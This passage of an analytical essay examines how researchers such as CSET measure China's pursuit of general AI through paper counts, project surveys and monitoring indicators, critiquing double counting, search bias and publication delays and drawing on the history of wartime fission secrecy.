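According to CSET, five Beijing institutions account for 587 papers, or 70 percent of the corpus. The five are Peking University, the Institute of Automation, Tsinghua, the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. CSET reached 587 by adding up their rows in the table:

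153 + 152 + 139 + 104 + 39 = 587

A paper with authors at two of these institutions appears in two rows, so the sum counts it twice. Such papers are probably common. Xu Bo, for example, runs both the Institute of Automation and the academy university's School of Artificial Intelligence, and Yang Yaodong, another of the ten most prolific authors, works at both Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. There must be some double counting, because the table's 12 rows add up to 883 papers, which is 104 percent of the 850 in the corpus.

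CSET's averages indicate roughly how much double counting there is. If 370 institutions average 3.9 papers each, the full list of institutions must contain about 1,440 entries, or 1.7 per paper. The five Beijing institutions account for 587 of those entries, or about 41 percent.

The five institutions' share of papers is a different figure, and nobody can calculate it without the list. It could be as high as 69 percent if no two of the five ever wrote a paper together. It would be 52 percent of the corpus, or 444 papers, if every paper from the academy's university also had an author at the Institute of Automation, every paper from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence also had one at Peking University or Tsinghua, and there was no other overlap.

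One solution is fractional counting, which Hung uses to compare countries. If a paper has four American authors, one Chinese and one French, the United States gets four-sixths of the credit and the others get one-sixth each, so the shares can't add up to more than the number of papers. For a question about Beijing alone, it would be simpler to count each paper once if any author gave a Beijing address.

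Even so, CSET is probably right about Beijing. Seven of the 12 institutions in the table are there, and the study has evidence besides paper counts. In November 2021 the city announced a General Artificial Intelligence Innovation Park in its Haidian district, and in October 2022 the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence began hosting a national key laboratory for the subject.

It is less clear whether Beijing's lead has anything to do with general AI. If Beijing produces about the same share of China's routine AI papers, its lead in this study would only reflect the number of universities and institutes in the capital. CSET did not compare the two shares. It also cautioned that Beijing might be only the most visible part of the effort, and in May 2025 Hannas and colleagues published a separate study of Wuhan as an alternative base for AGI.

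### Foreign affiliations and foreign influence

CSET counted papers that listed a foreign affiliation alongside a Chinese one:

| Location | Papers |
|---|---|
| United States | 66 |
| United Kingdom | 18 |
| Australia | 11 |
| Singapore | 11 |
| Canada | 7 |
| Japan | 5 |
| Germany, Italy, Taiwan, United Arab Emirates | 1 each |

The entries add up to 122, or 14 percent of 850. The number of different papers may be smaller, since a paper with both American and British affiliations is counted in two rows. But the table may also understate foreign involvement. It leaves out 13 papers by authors at the Chinese offices of Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft. Because CSET recorded only three or four authors for each paper, it could also have missed a foreign scientist in the middle of a longer list.

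The table may also omit the papers most likely to have foreign co-authors. CSET gives the table's source as CNKI, a database of mainly Chinese-language journals, but the corpus also includes papers from English-language journals and conferences. The source line may just be a mistake, because CSET gives the same source for its table of Chinese institutions and treats those figures as describing the whole corpus.

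One person had a large effect on the American figure. The papers' authors listed 28 affiliations with the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), compared with four each for Carnegie Mellon and MIT. CSET attributes the high UCLA count to Zhu Songchun, who ran a research centre there for 18 years before he became head of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. A paper that Zhu writes in Beijing with Chinese colleagues counts as entirely Chinese if he gives only his Chinese affiliation, even if it draws on his work in California.

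The 2020 survey suggests that this kind of influence is widespread. Hannas and colleagues reported that 86 percent of the 49 researchers who completed it had studied or worked abroad, and 88 percent considered foreign collaboration important to their research. Only 4 percent of the specialists in brain-inspired AI had foreign funding. The same study quotes the Institute of Automation as saying it sends more than 320 of its research staff abroad each year and receives more than 700 overseas visitors.

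Counting papers may also understate the importance of those written with foreign colleagues. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) found that joint work by Chinese and American researchers was more likely to be among the most highly cited than work by either country alone. Citations are only a rough guide to importance, and a paper with authors in two countries has more people to publicise it. Still, to judge whether foreigners drove the research, an analyst would need to look at the best papers separately, and at whose methods the Chinese papers built on.

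CSET's figures support the narrower claim that most of the work takes place in Chinese institutions, but they provide little evidence of where the ideas behind it came from. The same team wrote in 2022 that "virtually all Chinese technology programs benefit from foreign know-how".

### What CSET set out to do

CSET meant the corpus to substantiate claims that Chinese scientists had made elsewhere, and did not claim to have measured Chinese AI. It admitted gaps in its search and in its theory of how AGI will arrive. It also warned that countries and scientists do not usually share strategic research, so published papers may not give the full picture.

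These warnings are fair, but they omit the design's main weakness, which is that a team searching a very large literature for papers that support a claim will almost always find some. CSET described its purpose in one place as assessing whether the claims were plausible and in another as the "limited goal of validating claims". It did not say what result would have led it to call the claims empty, such as finding fewer than a set number of papers or less than a set share of Chinese AI research. The January 2025 study of language models has a similar design, and Hannas and colleagues describe one of its sections as citing research "that supports China's public-facing claims".

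Outsiders seem to have done little to test the study. Most of the public response was press coverage that repeated its findings, and no detailed critique of its method appears to have been published. CSET thanks three people for reading the manuscript, one of whom, Jennifer Wang, co-wrote the 2020 study. Critics have focused on the broader idea that the United States and China are racing to build AGI, which The Wire China has called a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". Their criticism is mostly about governments and companies, and it could be right even if every number in CSET's study were correct.

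### A better design

The most important change would be to apply the same procedure to a second country, and preferably a third. The United States would be an obvious choice, because its leading AI companies say openly that they want to build AGI. A country with plenty of AI research and no declared interest in AGI would show how many precursor papers to expect when nobody is aiming for it. Chinese papers from 2012 to 2016 would also be a useful comparison, since they came before the 2017 plan.

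The team should draw papers at random from each country's AI research instead of searching for relevant ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts read 2,000 abstracts from China and 2,000 from a country with no declared interest in AGI. They classify 60 of the Chinese papers (3 percent) and 58 of the others (2.9 percent) as precursor research. With samples of this size, chance could easily produce a difference of one percentage point, so this result would give no reason to think China unusual. If the experts instead classified 100 of the Chinese papers (5 percent) as precursor research, the gap of 2.1 points would be too large to attribute to chance.

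Screening an abstract took an average of 89 seconds in the software engineering study. At that rate, each expert would need about 99 hours to read all 4,000 abstracts, which is probably less work than assembling the 850 papers by hand. Drawing a fair sample could be harder than reading it. Hung notes that OpenAlex has institutional affiliations for only about 51 percent of AI publications. If the publications without affiliations differ from one country to another, the samples will differ too.

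The experts should also work without knowing where a paper comes from. A reader who sees the name of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence on a paper about robot arms may find more ambition in it than if she saw the name of a car manufacturer. Somebody else would need to remove the names of authors, institutions, funders and journals, and translate the Chinese papers into English. The experts might still recognize where some papers come from, for example if a model was tested on Chinese exam questions. The team could ask them to guess each paper's country, and conclude that the blinding had failed if they were usually right.

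Finally, the team should publish a list of every paper it considered, including those it rejected, with its decision on each, the search that found it, and all the authors' institutions. CSET says that its spreadsheet and papers are available for inspection, but its summary offers the data to "appropriate partners" rather than to the public. Copyright may prevent a team from posting the full text of the papers, but not their titles or its own decisions. Anyone could then count each Beijing paper only once, or see how institutions rank without the papers found by searching for famous scientists.

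## Following institutions and topics over time

CSET's 850 papers show which institutions published on a subject between 2018 and 2022, but not whether the effort was growing, because the team searched some years more thoroughly than others. To see change, an analyst has to repeat the same search at regular intervals. She may then notice that several scientists have moved to one laboratory, or that the number of papers on a topic has doubled in a year. She can also make a prediction and check it later.

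Keeping the search the same is difficult because databases drop sources and researchers adopt new terms. Changing the search can change the results even when the research itself has not changed.

### CSET's prototype watchboard

In 2022 Hannas and colleagues described a prototype "watchboard" for monitoring Chinese AI continuously. It combined a database, keyword alerts and a list of **indicators**, which are events or patterns that analysts choose in advance as signs that a program exists or is advancing.

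The database held organisations and people. The team began with institutions it already knew, then added Chinese presenters at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at institutes for brain-inspired AI, and authors from a limited search of CNKI. Links based on location, co-authorship and citations would let an analyst see, for example, that two laboratories had begun to publish together.

For the alerts, software would periodically search the database, CSET's merged collection of papers, news feeds and the wider internet for 100 to 200 terms, including the names of selected scientists. It would pass any matches to a person. The terms came from the team's published keyword list, which includes mistranslations.

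The team listed 31 general indicators. The table gives six of them, with examples of where an analyst might look for each and what else could explain it.

| Indicator | Where to look | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Known researchers move or gather in one place | Changes of affiliation in papers | Better pay |
| A researcher or line of research disappears | Gaps in publication records | Retirement or a new job |
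| Specialists arrive from abroad | Authors' earlier affiliations | Ordinary hiring |
| Budgets rise | Grant records and government budgets | AI spending is rising generally |
| Facilities expand | Building permits and press reports | Commercial demand |
| More articles define "intelligence" | Searches of titles and abstracts | Academic fashion |

Many of the 31 indicators, including "algorithmic advances", "hardware advances" and "investment decisions", would appear in any country with a growing AI industry. They would be more useful if each had a normal level and a threshold. For example, a rise in one institute's budget might count only if it clearly exceeded the rise in AI spending overall. The list also includes "black" (secret) AI programs, which an analyst would hope to detect with the other indicators.

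The team proposed a staff of 11 to run an expanded version. Six would need to know Chinese to collect material, check its quality and write the analysis. The others would be a database manager, a software engineer, an editor, a project manager and someone to deal with outside experts. According to the team, China has about 100,000 people monitoring foreign science and technology. The team thought no American intelligence agency was suited to own the project, and offered its methods to any non-commercial organisation in the United States or an allied country.

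It is unclear whether anyone accepted. In December 2025 Hannas and colleagues were still calling for "a broad monitoring effort", which suggests that the prototype had not grown into one. Anyone reviving the prototype would have to rebuild the alerts for new papers, because most of the six sources they drew on are no longer in CSET's merged collection.

### Counting projects instead of papers

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, counts projects that aim to build AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 active projects in 30 countries. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries.

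Nearly all of this apparent 60 percent growth in three years came from better searching. Both surveys used the AGI field's own journal and conferences, along with searches of the web and scholarly databases. In 2020 the team added Crunchbase, a database of companies, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and suggestions from readers. These additions turned up 26 of the 39 projects that were new to the survey. The team then checked which of the new projects had already existed in 2017 and raised that year's total from 45 to 70. Since then, 15 projects had started and 13 had stopped, so the real increase was two. An analyst who improves a paper search should likewise apply the new version to earlier years before claiming a trend.

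Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded each project's type of institution, country, size, stated goals, military connections and engagement with safety, and whether it shared its code. They counted a project as active if it had been active at any time in the previous three years, so one that closed in 2019 still appears in the 2020 total.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found military connections for nine of the 72 projects they surveyed and could not determine whether another 61 had any. They counted any connection, even for work unrelated to AGI. Seven of the nine projects were American, and most of those had research funding from military agencies. The other two, the China Brain Project and the Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, belonged to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and had worked with China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences. The researchers found no public evidence of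 a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but they noted that such a program might be secret.

The United States led 32 projects, China five and Britain four. China's five included the research laboratories of Baidu and Tencent. China was a partner in another four, and the United States was involved in six of the nine projects that China led or joined. The number of projects led from China was the same in 2017 and 2020, despite the Chinese government's 2017 plan.

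The American lead is partly a result of the method. The team searched mainly in English, and it included groups working only on deep learning, the technique behind most modern AI, if they explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. CSET's team, working from Chinese sources, named 20 Chinese organisations focused on AGI in 2022. The two lists use different definitions, but the search language probably explains part of the gap.

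A project survey can include companies and programmers who never publish papers, but it counts each project as one, regardless of size. The largest project in the 2020 survey had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest.

### Xiamen University

In 2008 the AGI researcher Hugo de Garis began a project to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China. It involved about 20 people. Ben Goertzel, another AGI researcher, worked with the laboratory during a four-week visit to China, which he describes in the blog post *Will China Build AGI First?* (2009). Baum concluded in 2017 that the project had apparently ended when de Garis retired around 2010, and did not count it as active.

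When Hannas and colleagues looked again in 2021, they found that the university had a reinvigorated Institute of Artificial Intelligence with an unusually large number of tenured and tenure-track posts. Researchers at the university were still publishing on AGI, and their output had fallen only temporarily after the project closed. The scale on the team's chart only goes up to 16 papers a year, so a few authors could account for the recovery.

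Some of the team's other evidence is direct. Ji Rongrong, a professor at the institute, told a newspaper that solving catastrophic forgetting was the "key to AGI". Jiang Min, a member of de Garis's original team, still worked on AGI and wrote papers with Goertzel. The institute and Tencent announced that combining different kinds of data, such as text and images, would lead to AGI.

Other evidence shows only association. Xiamen researchers had written papers with several organisations that the team linked to AGI:

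- Tencent: 93
- Huawei: 46
- Baidu: 24
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation: 16
- Alibaba: 11

Tencent does much besides AGI research, and the team does not report what the 93 papers were about, so they could all be about something unrelated, such as video compression. Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that the papers show only that collaboration networks exist. An analyst could learn much more by checking the 93 abstracts against her list of precursors, which would take two to three hours at 89 seconds each.

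The team admitted that it had not found a "hot" AGI program at Xiamen, but called this "likely a distinction without a difference". The difference matters, because scientists can be interested in AGI without their university having a program to build it. There is good evidence that some people at Xiamen were interested in AGI, but only weak evidence that the university had made AGI its mission. Baum may have been right to drop the project, and Hannas and colleagues may also have been right that interest in AGI had survived it.

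Other large Chinese universities with AI institutes might also have partners at Tencent and a professor who mentions AGI in an interview. Running the same searches on two or three of them would show whether Xiamen was unusual.

### Wuhan

Hannas and colleagues described their monitoring as a success in Xiamen and a failure in Wuhan, an industrial city in central China. In mid-2021 they ranked Chinese organisations by the number of AI papers each had published in CNKI's journals in 2020. Wuhan University's School of Information Management came second, with 1,249 papers, and two other Wuhan universities were in the top 20. This surprised the team, who thought their earlier research should have found the school.

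A high count from a school of information management is not good evidence of work on AGI, because these schools study subjects such as libraries, archives and the organisation of documents, and their researchers can use AI for all of these without trying to make it more general. North China Electric Power University is also in the top 20, and the team did not treat it as a possible centre of AGI research.

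The ranking doesn't show Wuhan rising, either.

| | AI papers in 2015 | AI papers in 2020 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan University School of Information Management | 1,037 | 1,249 | 20% |
| Wuhan University of Technology | 345 | 632 | 83% |
| Huazhong University of Science and Technology | 459 | 595 | 30% |
| All three | 1,841 | 2,476 | 34% |
| Whole top 20 | 10,866 | 15,948 | 47% |

The School of Information Management ranked first in 2015, two years before the national AI plan, and later slipped to second. The three Wuhan institutions together grew more slowly than the top 20 as a whole. Renmin University in Beijing rose from 80th to seventh. The ranking compares single schools with whole universities and omits English-language journals and conferences.

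The team's better evidence came from outside the paper counts. In May 2021 an AI computing centre opened in Wuhan. The same month, the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". In July the institute announced a model combining images, text and audio, which would use the new centre's computers. These announcements state an aim and identify who is pursuing it. An analyst could have found them with a news alert for 通用人工智能 and the names of Chinese cities.

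Grants were an earlier but more ambiguous clue. The National Natural Science Foundation had awarded about $10.2 million to Luo Qingming of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, when its average grant for combining AI and brain research was under $120,000. But the money was for a system to map whole brains. CSET excluded pure neuroscience from its 2023 study, so by that standard Luo's grant, the largest in the Wuhan case, might not have counted as AGI research.

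Looking back, the team also noticed that a Wuhan academic had sponsored China's annual AGI conference since 2016. Hindsight makes such clues seem more telling than they were, because an analyst who already knows the answer will look for signs of it. To test whether the clues could have predicted Wuhan's role, the team would have to check how many other Chinese cities had a similar mix of large grants, conferences and new computing centres without becoming hubs of AGI research.

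In May 2025 the team devoted a study to Wuhan. Summarising it that December, Hannas and colleagues described the city as the starting point for a planned nationwide "social simulator". This is an embodied AI system that the government intends to use to improve production and social interaction while working toward AGI. By then, a large centre for collecting robot data was under way in the city and a centre for humanoid robots had opened. This is much stronger evidence of a local commitment than the 2020 ranking. However, it concerns what officials and developers intend and doesn't show that the simulator would produce AGI.

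### Counting papers on embodied AI

The December 2025 study counted Chinese papers on embodied AI published from January 2022 to September 2025. The count is an example of how to follow a topic over time, whether or not work on embodied AI is a precursor of AGI.

The team searched CNKI and CSET's merged collection for five terms: "embodied AI", "embodied intelligence", "embodied artificial intelligence", 具身智能 and 具身人工智能. It searched only titles and abstracts, kept papers with at least one author at a Chinese institution, and removed duplicates. The number of papers rose briefly in the first quarter of 2023, then began a continuous rise in the next quarter, with a spike in the second quarter of 2025.

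| Institution | Papers |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | 43 |
| Peking University | 26 |
| Zhejiang University | 17 |
| Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | 16 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 15 |
| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | 15 |
| University of Science and Technology of China | 15 |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | 13 |
| Tongji University | 13 |
| China Unicom | 11 |
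| Sun Yat-sen University | 8 |
| University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | 7 |

Nine of the 12 institutions in the table are in Beijing or Shanghai. None is in Wuhan, which is prominent elsewhere in the study, so an analyst relying on the table would have missed the city again. The table also includes almost no companies. It leaves out many that published only a few papers each, and one Beijing district alone has 297 companies working on embodied AI.

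These are small numbers for nearly four years. Even Tsinghua, the university with the most embodied AI papers in China, had only 43, or about one a month. The search probably missed a lot of robotics papers that didn't use the word "embodied".

That also makes the rise hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese researchers publish 1,000 papers on robot learning in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Only 20 of the 2022 papers use the word "embodied", but 220 of the 2025 papers do because it has become fashionable. The search would show an elevenfold increase, although the research had grown by only 10 percent. To separate growth in research from the change in wording, the team could have counted all papers on robot learning over the same period and tracked the share that used the new term.

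Hannas and colleagues connect the brief rise in early 2023 with the appearance of embodied AI centres in Beijing and Shanghai, but their own timeline makes this unlikely. The Beijing centre opened in November 2023, and the earliest government document they list dates from the end of May. Researchers would also have written many of that winter's papers in 2022.

The count doesn't separate research on AGI from ordinary robotics. A paper on a better robotic gripper counts if its abstract contains one of the five terms. A manager at China Unicom, a telephone company, said the company was upgrading its mobile networks to support embodied AI, so some of its 11 papers may be about networks rather than intelligence. Hannas and colleagues could have estimated how much of the work bears on AGI by reading a random sample of papers from each quarter and counting how many tested whether a skill carried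 over to new objects, places or machines.

The study also reports that eight leading universities plan to offer a degree in embodied intelligence. These plans don't show whether the state is pursuing AGI either, but they may be a better sign of lasting commitment than a quarter with many publications, because a university has to hire staff and recruit students for several years.

### How old the evidence is

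Papers take time to reach an analyst, who then needs more time to study them. The papers in the 2020 study by Hannas and colleagues dated from 2016 on average, so they were typically about four years old when the study came out. Those in CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research*, published in 2023, dated from 2021 on average, so they were typically about two years old.

The research is older than the papers that describe it. For example, a laboratory might finish an experiment in January 2024 and submit a paper in April. A journal publishes it in January 2025, and a database adds it in March. An analyst completes her corpus that September, and her report appears in May 2026, 28 months after the experiment. Preprints remove most of the wait for a journal, but many Chinese-language papers never appear as preprints.

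In October 2026, a study with a two-year delay would describe the autumn of 2024. That was before March 2025, when China's premier first included embodied AI in his annual report to the legislature, so the study would omit the surge in papers on the subject that spring. It would also omit the Shanghai Innovation Institute's work on AI that designs neural networks, and what researchers have since learned about using teams of AI agents to improve language models.

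How much the age of the research matters depends on the question. A finding that the Institute of Automation works on brain-inspired AI will probably hold for years, because institutes change direction slowly, but a finding that Chinese robots struggle to transfer skills from simulation to the real world could be out of date before the report appears. An analyst should therefore give the date of the research behind any claim about capability, and check recent preprints and product releases before using the claim to describe the present.

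Counting papers is much faster than having experts read them. The December 2025 study included papers from as recently as September, although its figures for the last quarter were incomplete. Recent quarters always look low at first because databases are still adding papers, and an analyst may mistake this for a decline. She can correct for it by repeating earlier counts to see how much they have grown. Suppose she finds 200 papers for one quarter soon after it ends, and 260 when she repeats the search six months later. If her first count for the next quarter is 220, the final figure will probably be closer to 286 (220 × 1.3), provided the databases are adding papers at the same rate as before.

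## Work that is not published and papers that mislead

An analyst who relies on published papers can miss a program because its scientists don't publish, or wrongly believe in one because researchers exaggerate the purpose or quality of their work. A more thorough search won't fix either error. She has to judge what an absence of papers means and whether the papers she finds describe real and relevant work.

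### The missing fission papers

In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) looked through foreign journals for work on nuclear fission, the splitting of atoms that makes an atomic bomb possible. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new papers on nuclear physics. The Linda Hall Library gives a broader version, in which nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. Flyorov concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union start its own.

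Americans had also failed to respond to the discovery of spontaneous fission. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, repeats a claim that this silence helped convince the Soviets that work on a bomb was under way. He also suggests that Americans may not have responded because the Soviet Union had signed a pact with Nazi Germany.

Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how physicists themselves chose to withhold work on nuclear fission. In spring 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to delay printing papers on chain reactions. Under his plan, they would still send papers to journals to establish who had been first, and would share results privately. Leading British physicists and several American groups agreed to cooperate. The plan collapsed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris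 refused and, that April, published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany withheld their fission work, but Americans went on publishing.

American censorship of fission research began in June 1940. That month two Berkeley physicists published the first step toward making plutonium, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group let harmless papers through and withheld the others. Within weeks it controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

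The government took no part in withholding these papers. President Roosevelt approved work to explore a bomb only in October 1941, so for more than a year the American silence reflected physicists' fears, not a state weapons program. If Flyorov had concluded in late 1940 that the United States was building a bomb, he would have been wrong.

Flerov's letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference.

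Moscow already had better evidence in the Maud Report, in which a British government committee judged a bomb feasible. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) explains that a spy in London had passed on the report, which reached Moscow in October 1941. Nobody acted on it, partly because the German army was approaching the city and partly because the secret police chief, Lavrenty Beria, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small research project on 28 September 1942, after more intelligence had arrived, and turned it into a crash program only after the bombing of Hiroshima. A summary in the University of Maryland Digital Archive credits both Stalin's scientists and his spies. The missing papers gave the Soviet government a reason to investigate, but it had far more direct evidence by the time it committed even modest resources.

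### When an absence of papers means something

Flyorov could notice the gap because he knew how much physicists had been publishing. In 1939 fission was so widely studied that the physicist Enrico Fermi assumed every nuclear physics laboratory was working on it, and the popular press had covered chain reactions. Papers on such an active subject are unlikely to stop appearing by chance.

An analyst can estimate how unlikely a gap is from the earlier rate. If papers appear independently of one another, then:

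chance of no papers in a period = e^(−average number per period)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country's laboratories publish an average of five papers a quarter on AI that runs its own experiments, and then publish none. The chance of an empty quarter is e^(−5), or about 0.7 percent. If the average had been one paper a quarter, the chance would be 37 percent, and the gap would mean nothing.

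Even the first result is weaker evidence if the analyst is watching many topics. If she follows 100 topics like this one for a year, she makes 400 quarterly checks and should expect about three empty quarters by chance. Papers also tend to appear in batches, for example after a conference, which makes empty quarters more common than the formula implies. Data for the latest quarter may also be incomplete.

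A gap too large to be chance can still have an innocent cause. The German invasion of June 1941 interrupted Soviet fission research. Many physicists joined the army or switched to other war work, and the leading institutes moved east. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of uranium, but the war prevented them from publishing the result. An American who noticed that Soviet fission papers were no longer appearing, and reasoned as Flyorov did, would have inferred a bomb program when the work had almost stopped.

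A gap in a state's publications is also hard to interpret when secrecy covers many fields. *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period* describes how institutes in the humanities and social sciences eventually won the right to decide whether a work needed a secrecy check. Since even historians faced such checks, an absence of papers on one branch of physics would hardly have stood out. American analysts had little other evidence. According to Holloway (1996), the United States knew very little about the Soviet bomb effort in the late 1940s, and its estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb varied widely.

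An analyst who finds a gap can check the other explanations before she considers a secret program.

| Explanation | What to check |
|---|---|
| The database lost a source | Did papers on unrelated subjects disappear on the same date? |
| The authors changed jobs | Where do they work now? |
| The topic went out of fashion | Did papers from other countries fall too? |
| A company is protecting a product | Did it later sell something that uses the method? |
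| The state has restricted all research | Did other fields go quiet? |
| The state has a secret program | Did several rival laboratories stop publishing on one narrow topic while their scientists stayed in place and published on other things? |

The last pattern most resembles what happened in 1940 and would justify a closer look. But Breit's committee showed that scientists can produce that pattern without a state program.

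A steady flow of papers also does not prove that nothing is hidden. Breit's committee let harmless papers through, so some work on fission could still appear while the important results stayed unpublished.

### Companies that keep their work to themselves

The silence of 1940 was informative partly because university scientists would not have accepted the sacrifices it required without a strong reason. A young physicist who didn't publish had trouble making a name, and Szilard suggested paying such people extra to compensate them. Breit told editors that he expected to print the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates.

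A company that sells AI models has an incentive to withhold its methods, because publishing them helps its competitors. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware and training method, citing both competition and safety. An analyst who took a Chinese company's silence as a sign of a state program would have to interpret OpenAI's silence the same way.

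Some Chinese companies disclose more. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model described the design in detail and gave the computing time used for training. But its cost estimate of about $5.6 million covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Readers could therefore learn a good deal about how the model worked, but not how large an effort had produced it. Other companies publicise a result and keep the method private, as MiniMax did with its claim about AI-written code.

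Unpublished research is a serious problem for a study based on papers, because companies do much of the work on large language models. CSET's 2023 corpus has no companies among its leading institutions, but an analyst would be wrong to infer from this that companies had little interest in general AI, because the corpus covers only the work they publish.

A change at a public institute would be more informative, because an institute depends less on sales and more on scientific reputation than a company does. If the Institute of Automation stopped publishing on catastrophic forgetting but continued to publish on vision and speech, that would be worth investigating, though the reason could still be commercial. The institute works with Huawei, and Chinese professors sometimes start companies, as Tang Jie of Tsinghua did with Zhipu. A professor who starts a company may stop publishing on its main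 product for the same reason OpenAI did.

### Papers that outsiders cannot read

Sometimes papers exist but an analyst can't get them, for reasons that may have nothing to do with secrecy. In 2023, CSET could not read Chinese theses because of a gap in its library's subscription.

Other gaps do result from decisions in China. In spring 2023 CNKI suspended many foreign universities' access to theses, conference proceedings and some other collections. But restrictions this broad affect papers on medicine and literature as well as AI, so they are poor evidence that the state is hiding AGI research in particular.

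An analyst should record which collections she could open and when, because access differs between libraries and can change during a project. If she can see titles but not full texts, as CSET could with the theses, she can still count the titles that match her list of precursors. She should report that count separately, because she can learn little about a method from a title.

CSET worries that governments will make false assumptions, like those behind the "missile gap", when they can't see each other's research. It also considers it highly likely that a country will turn to spying if it can't judge a rival's progress from open sources. The rival will then hide more of its research, leaving each side with even less information.

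The history of fission supports part of this argument. American silence alarmed Flyorov, and Soviet leaders relied on stolen documents. But Weart found that the paper Joliot's group published in April 1939 prompted official research programs in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Reading a rival's papers can correct a government's exaggerated fears, but it can also give that government good reason to start its own program.

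### Fake papers, inflated citations and fashionable labels

CSET says poor or fake scholarship "plagued China for decades". One cause was the pressure to publish. For years many Chinese universities paid cash bonuses for papers in prestigious journals, until two ministries told them to stop in 2020. Elsewhere, people under similar pressure have bought papers from **paper mills**, businesses that sell fabricated or ghostwritten papers.

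Some fake papers are easy to recognise. Software that disguises copied text by substituting synonyms has turned "artificial intelligence" into "counterfeit consciousness". Since CSET's list of precursors includes machine consciousness, a search for "consciousness" could return such a paper. Other warning signs include near-identical papers by unrelated authors, images reused across papers, and references that have nothing to do with the text.

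Paper mills probably distort the total number of AI papers more than the number on precursors of AGI, because a routine paper that applies a known method to new data is easier to fake than a convincing advance in machine reasoning. This can make a country look less interested in AGI than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country publishes 100,000 AI papers and 1,000 of them, or 1 percent, are on precursors. If 20,000 of the routine papers are fake, the share among genuine papers is 1.25 percent. An analyst comparing two countries would have to check a random sample of routine papers from each for fakes, even though she plans to exclude routine papers from her corpus.

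Citations are also easy to inflate, because authors can cite themselves and one another. CSET's points system gave a point for frequent citation, and since most recent papers have few citations, a handful from colleagues could be enough to earn it. This probably did little harm to the study, because the points system had a limited role in it. Inflated citations would be a bigger problem for an analyst who ranked institutions by citations.

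One remedy is to recount without citations from the authors' own institutions and regular co-authors. In an invented example, two papers have 40 citations each, and the recount leaves one with 32 and the other with 6. The analyst then has little evidence that outsiders found the second paper useful, though it isn't necessarily bad, because a large institute in a small field will naturally cite itself.

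Labels are harder to check because the research may be genuine. Relabelling may explain some of the jump in papers on brain-inspired AI during the Chinese government's 2016 push. Use of the term 通用人工智能 may have had a similar boost in April 2023, when a Politburo meeting chaired by Xi Jinping called for attention to its development.

To test this, an analyst could find authors who first used the term in an abstract after that meeting, and compare those papers with the ones they wrote in the two years before. If an author still uses the same methods and data and cites mostly the same work, the author has changed only the label. If she finds this for 35 of 50 authors, at most 15 have changed their research. She should make the same comparison for authors who never adopted the term, because some researchers change direction every year regardless of what the government says.

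Papers that relabel old work as a step toward AGI don't belong in a count of new AGI research, but they are worth recording separately. If scientists across a country begin to relabel their work this way, they probably think that funders, journals or employers will reward them for it.

### North Korea

North Korea publishes far less AI research than China. *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in the country, searched the Scopus database for about 800 technical terms related to AI. It found 161 publications with North Korean authors from 2017 to 2023, which put the country 145th out of 160, while China had about 860,000. Both figures include papers that only use statistical methods common in AI. The raw data also wrongly listed some South Korean institutions as North Korean, an error that could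 easily distort so small a total if left uncorrected.

North Korea has published so few AI papers that finding none on AGI would be almost no evidence that it isn't pursuing AGI. If, for illustration, 1 percent of those papers were about precursors to AGI, the expected number of such papers over the seven years would be 1.6, with a 20 percent chance of finding none.

Scopus also omits North Korean journals such as *Information Science*, which in 2022 published one of the country's most sensitive known AI studies. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) describes it as a battle simulation in which a program learned by trial and error, earning rewards for winning, surviving, and hitting the enemy with a high share of its shells. The North Korean paper cites a study of air combat by Chinese researchers with military ties. The simulation is an obvious military concern,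 but it applies a known method to one kind of task, so an analyst looking for research on general AI would leave it out.

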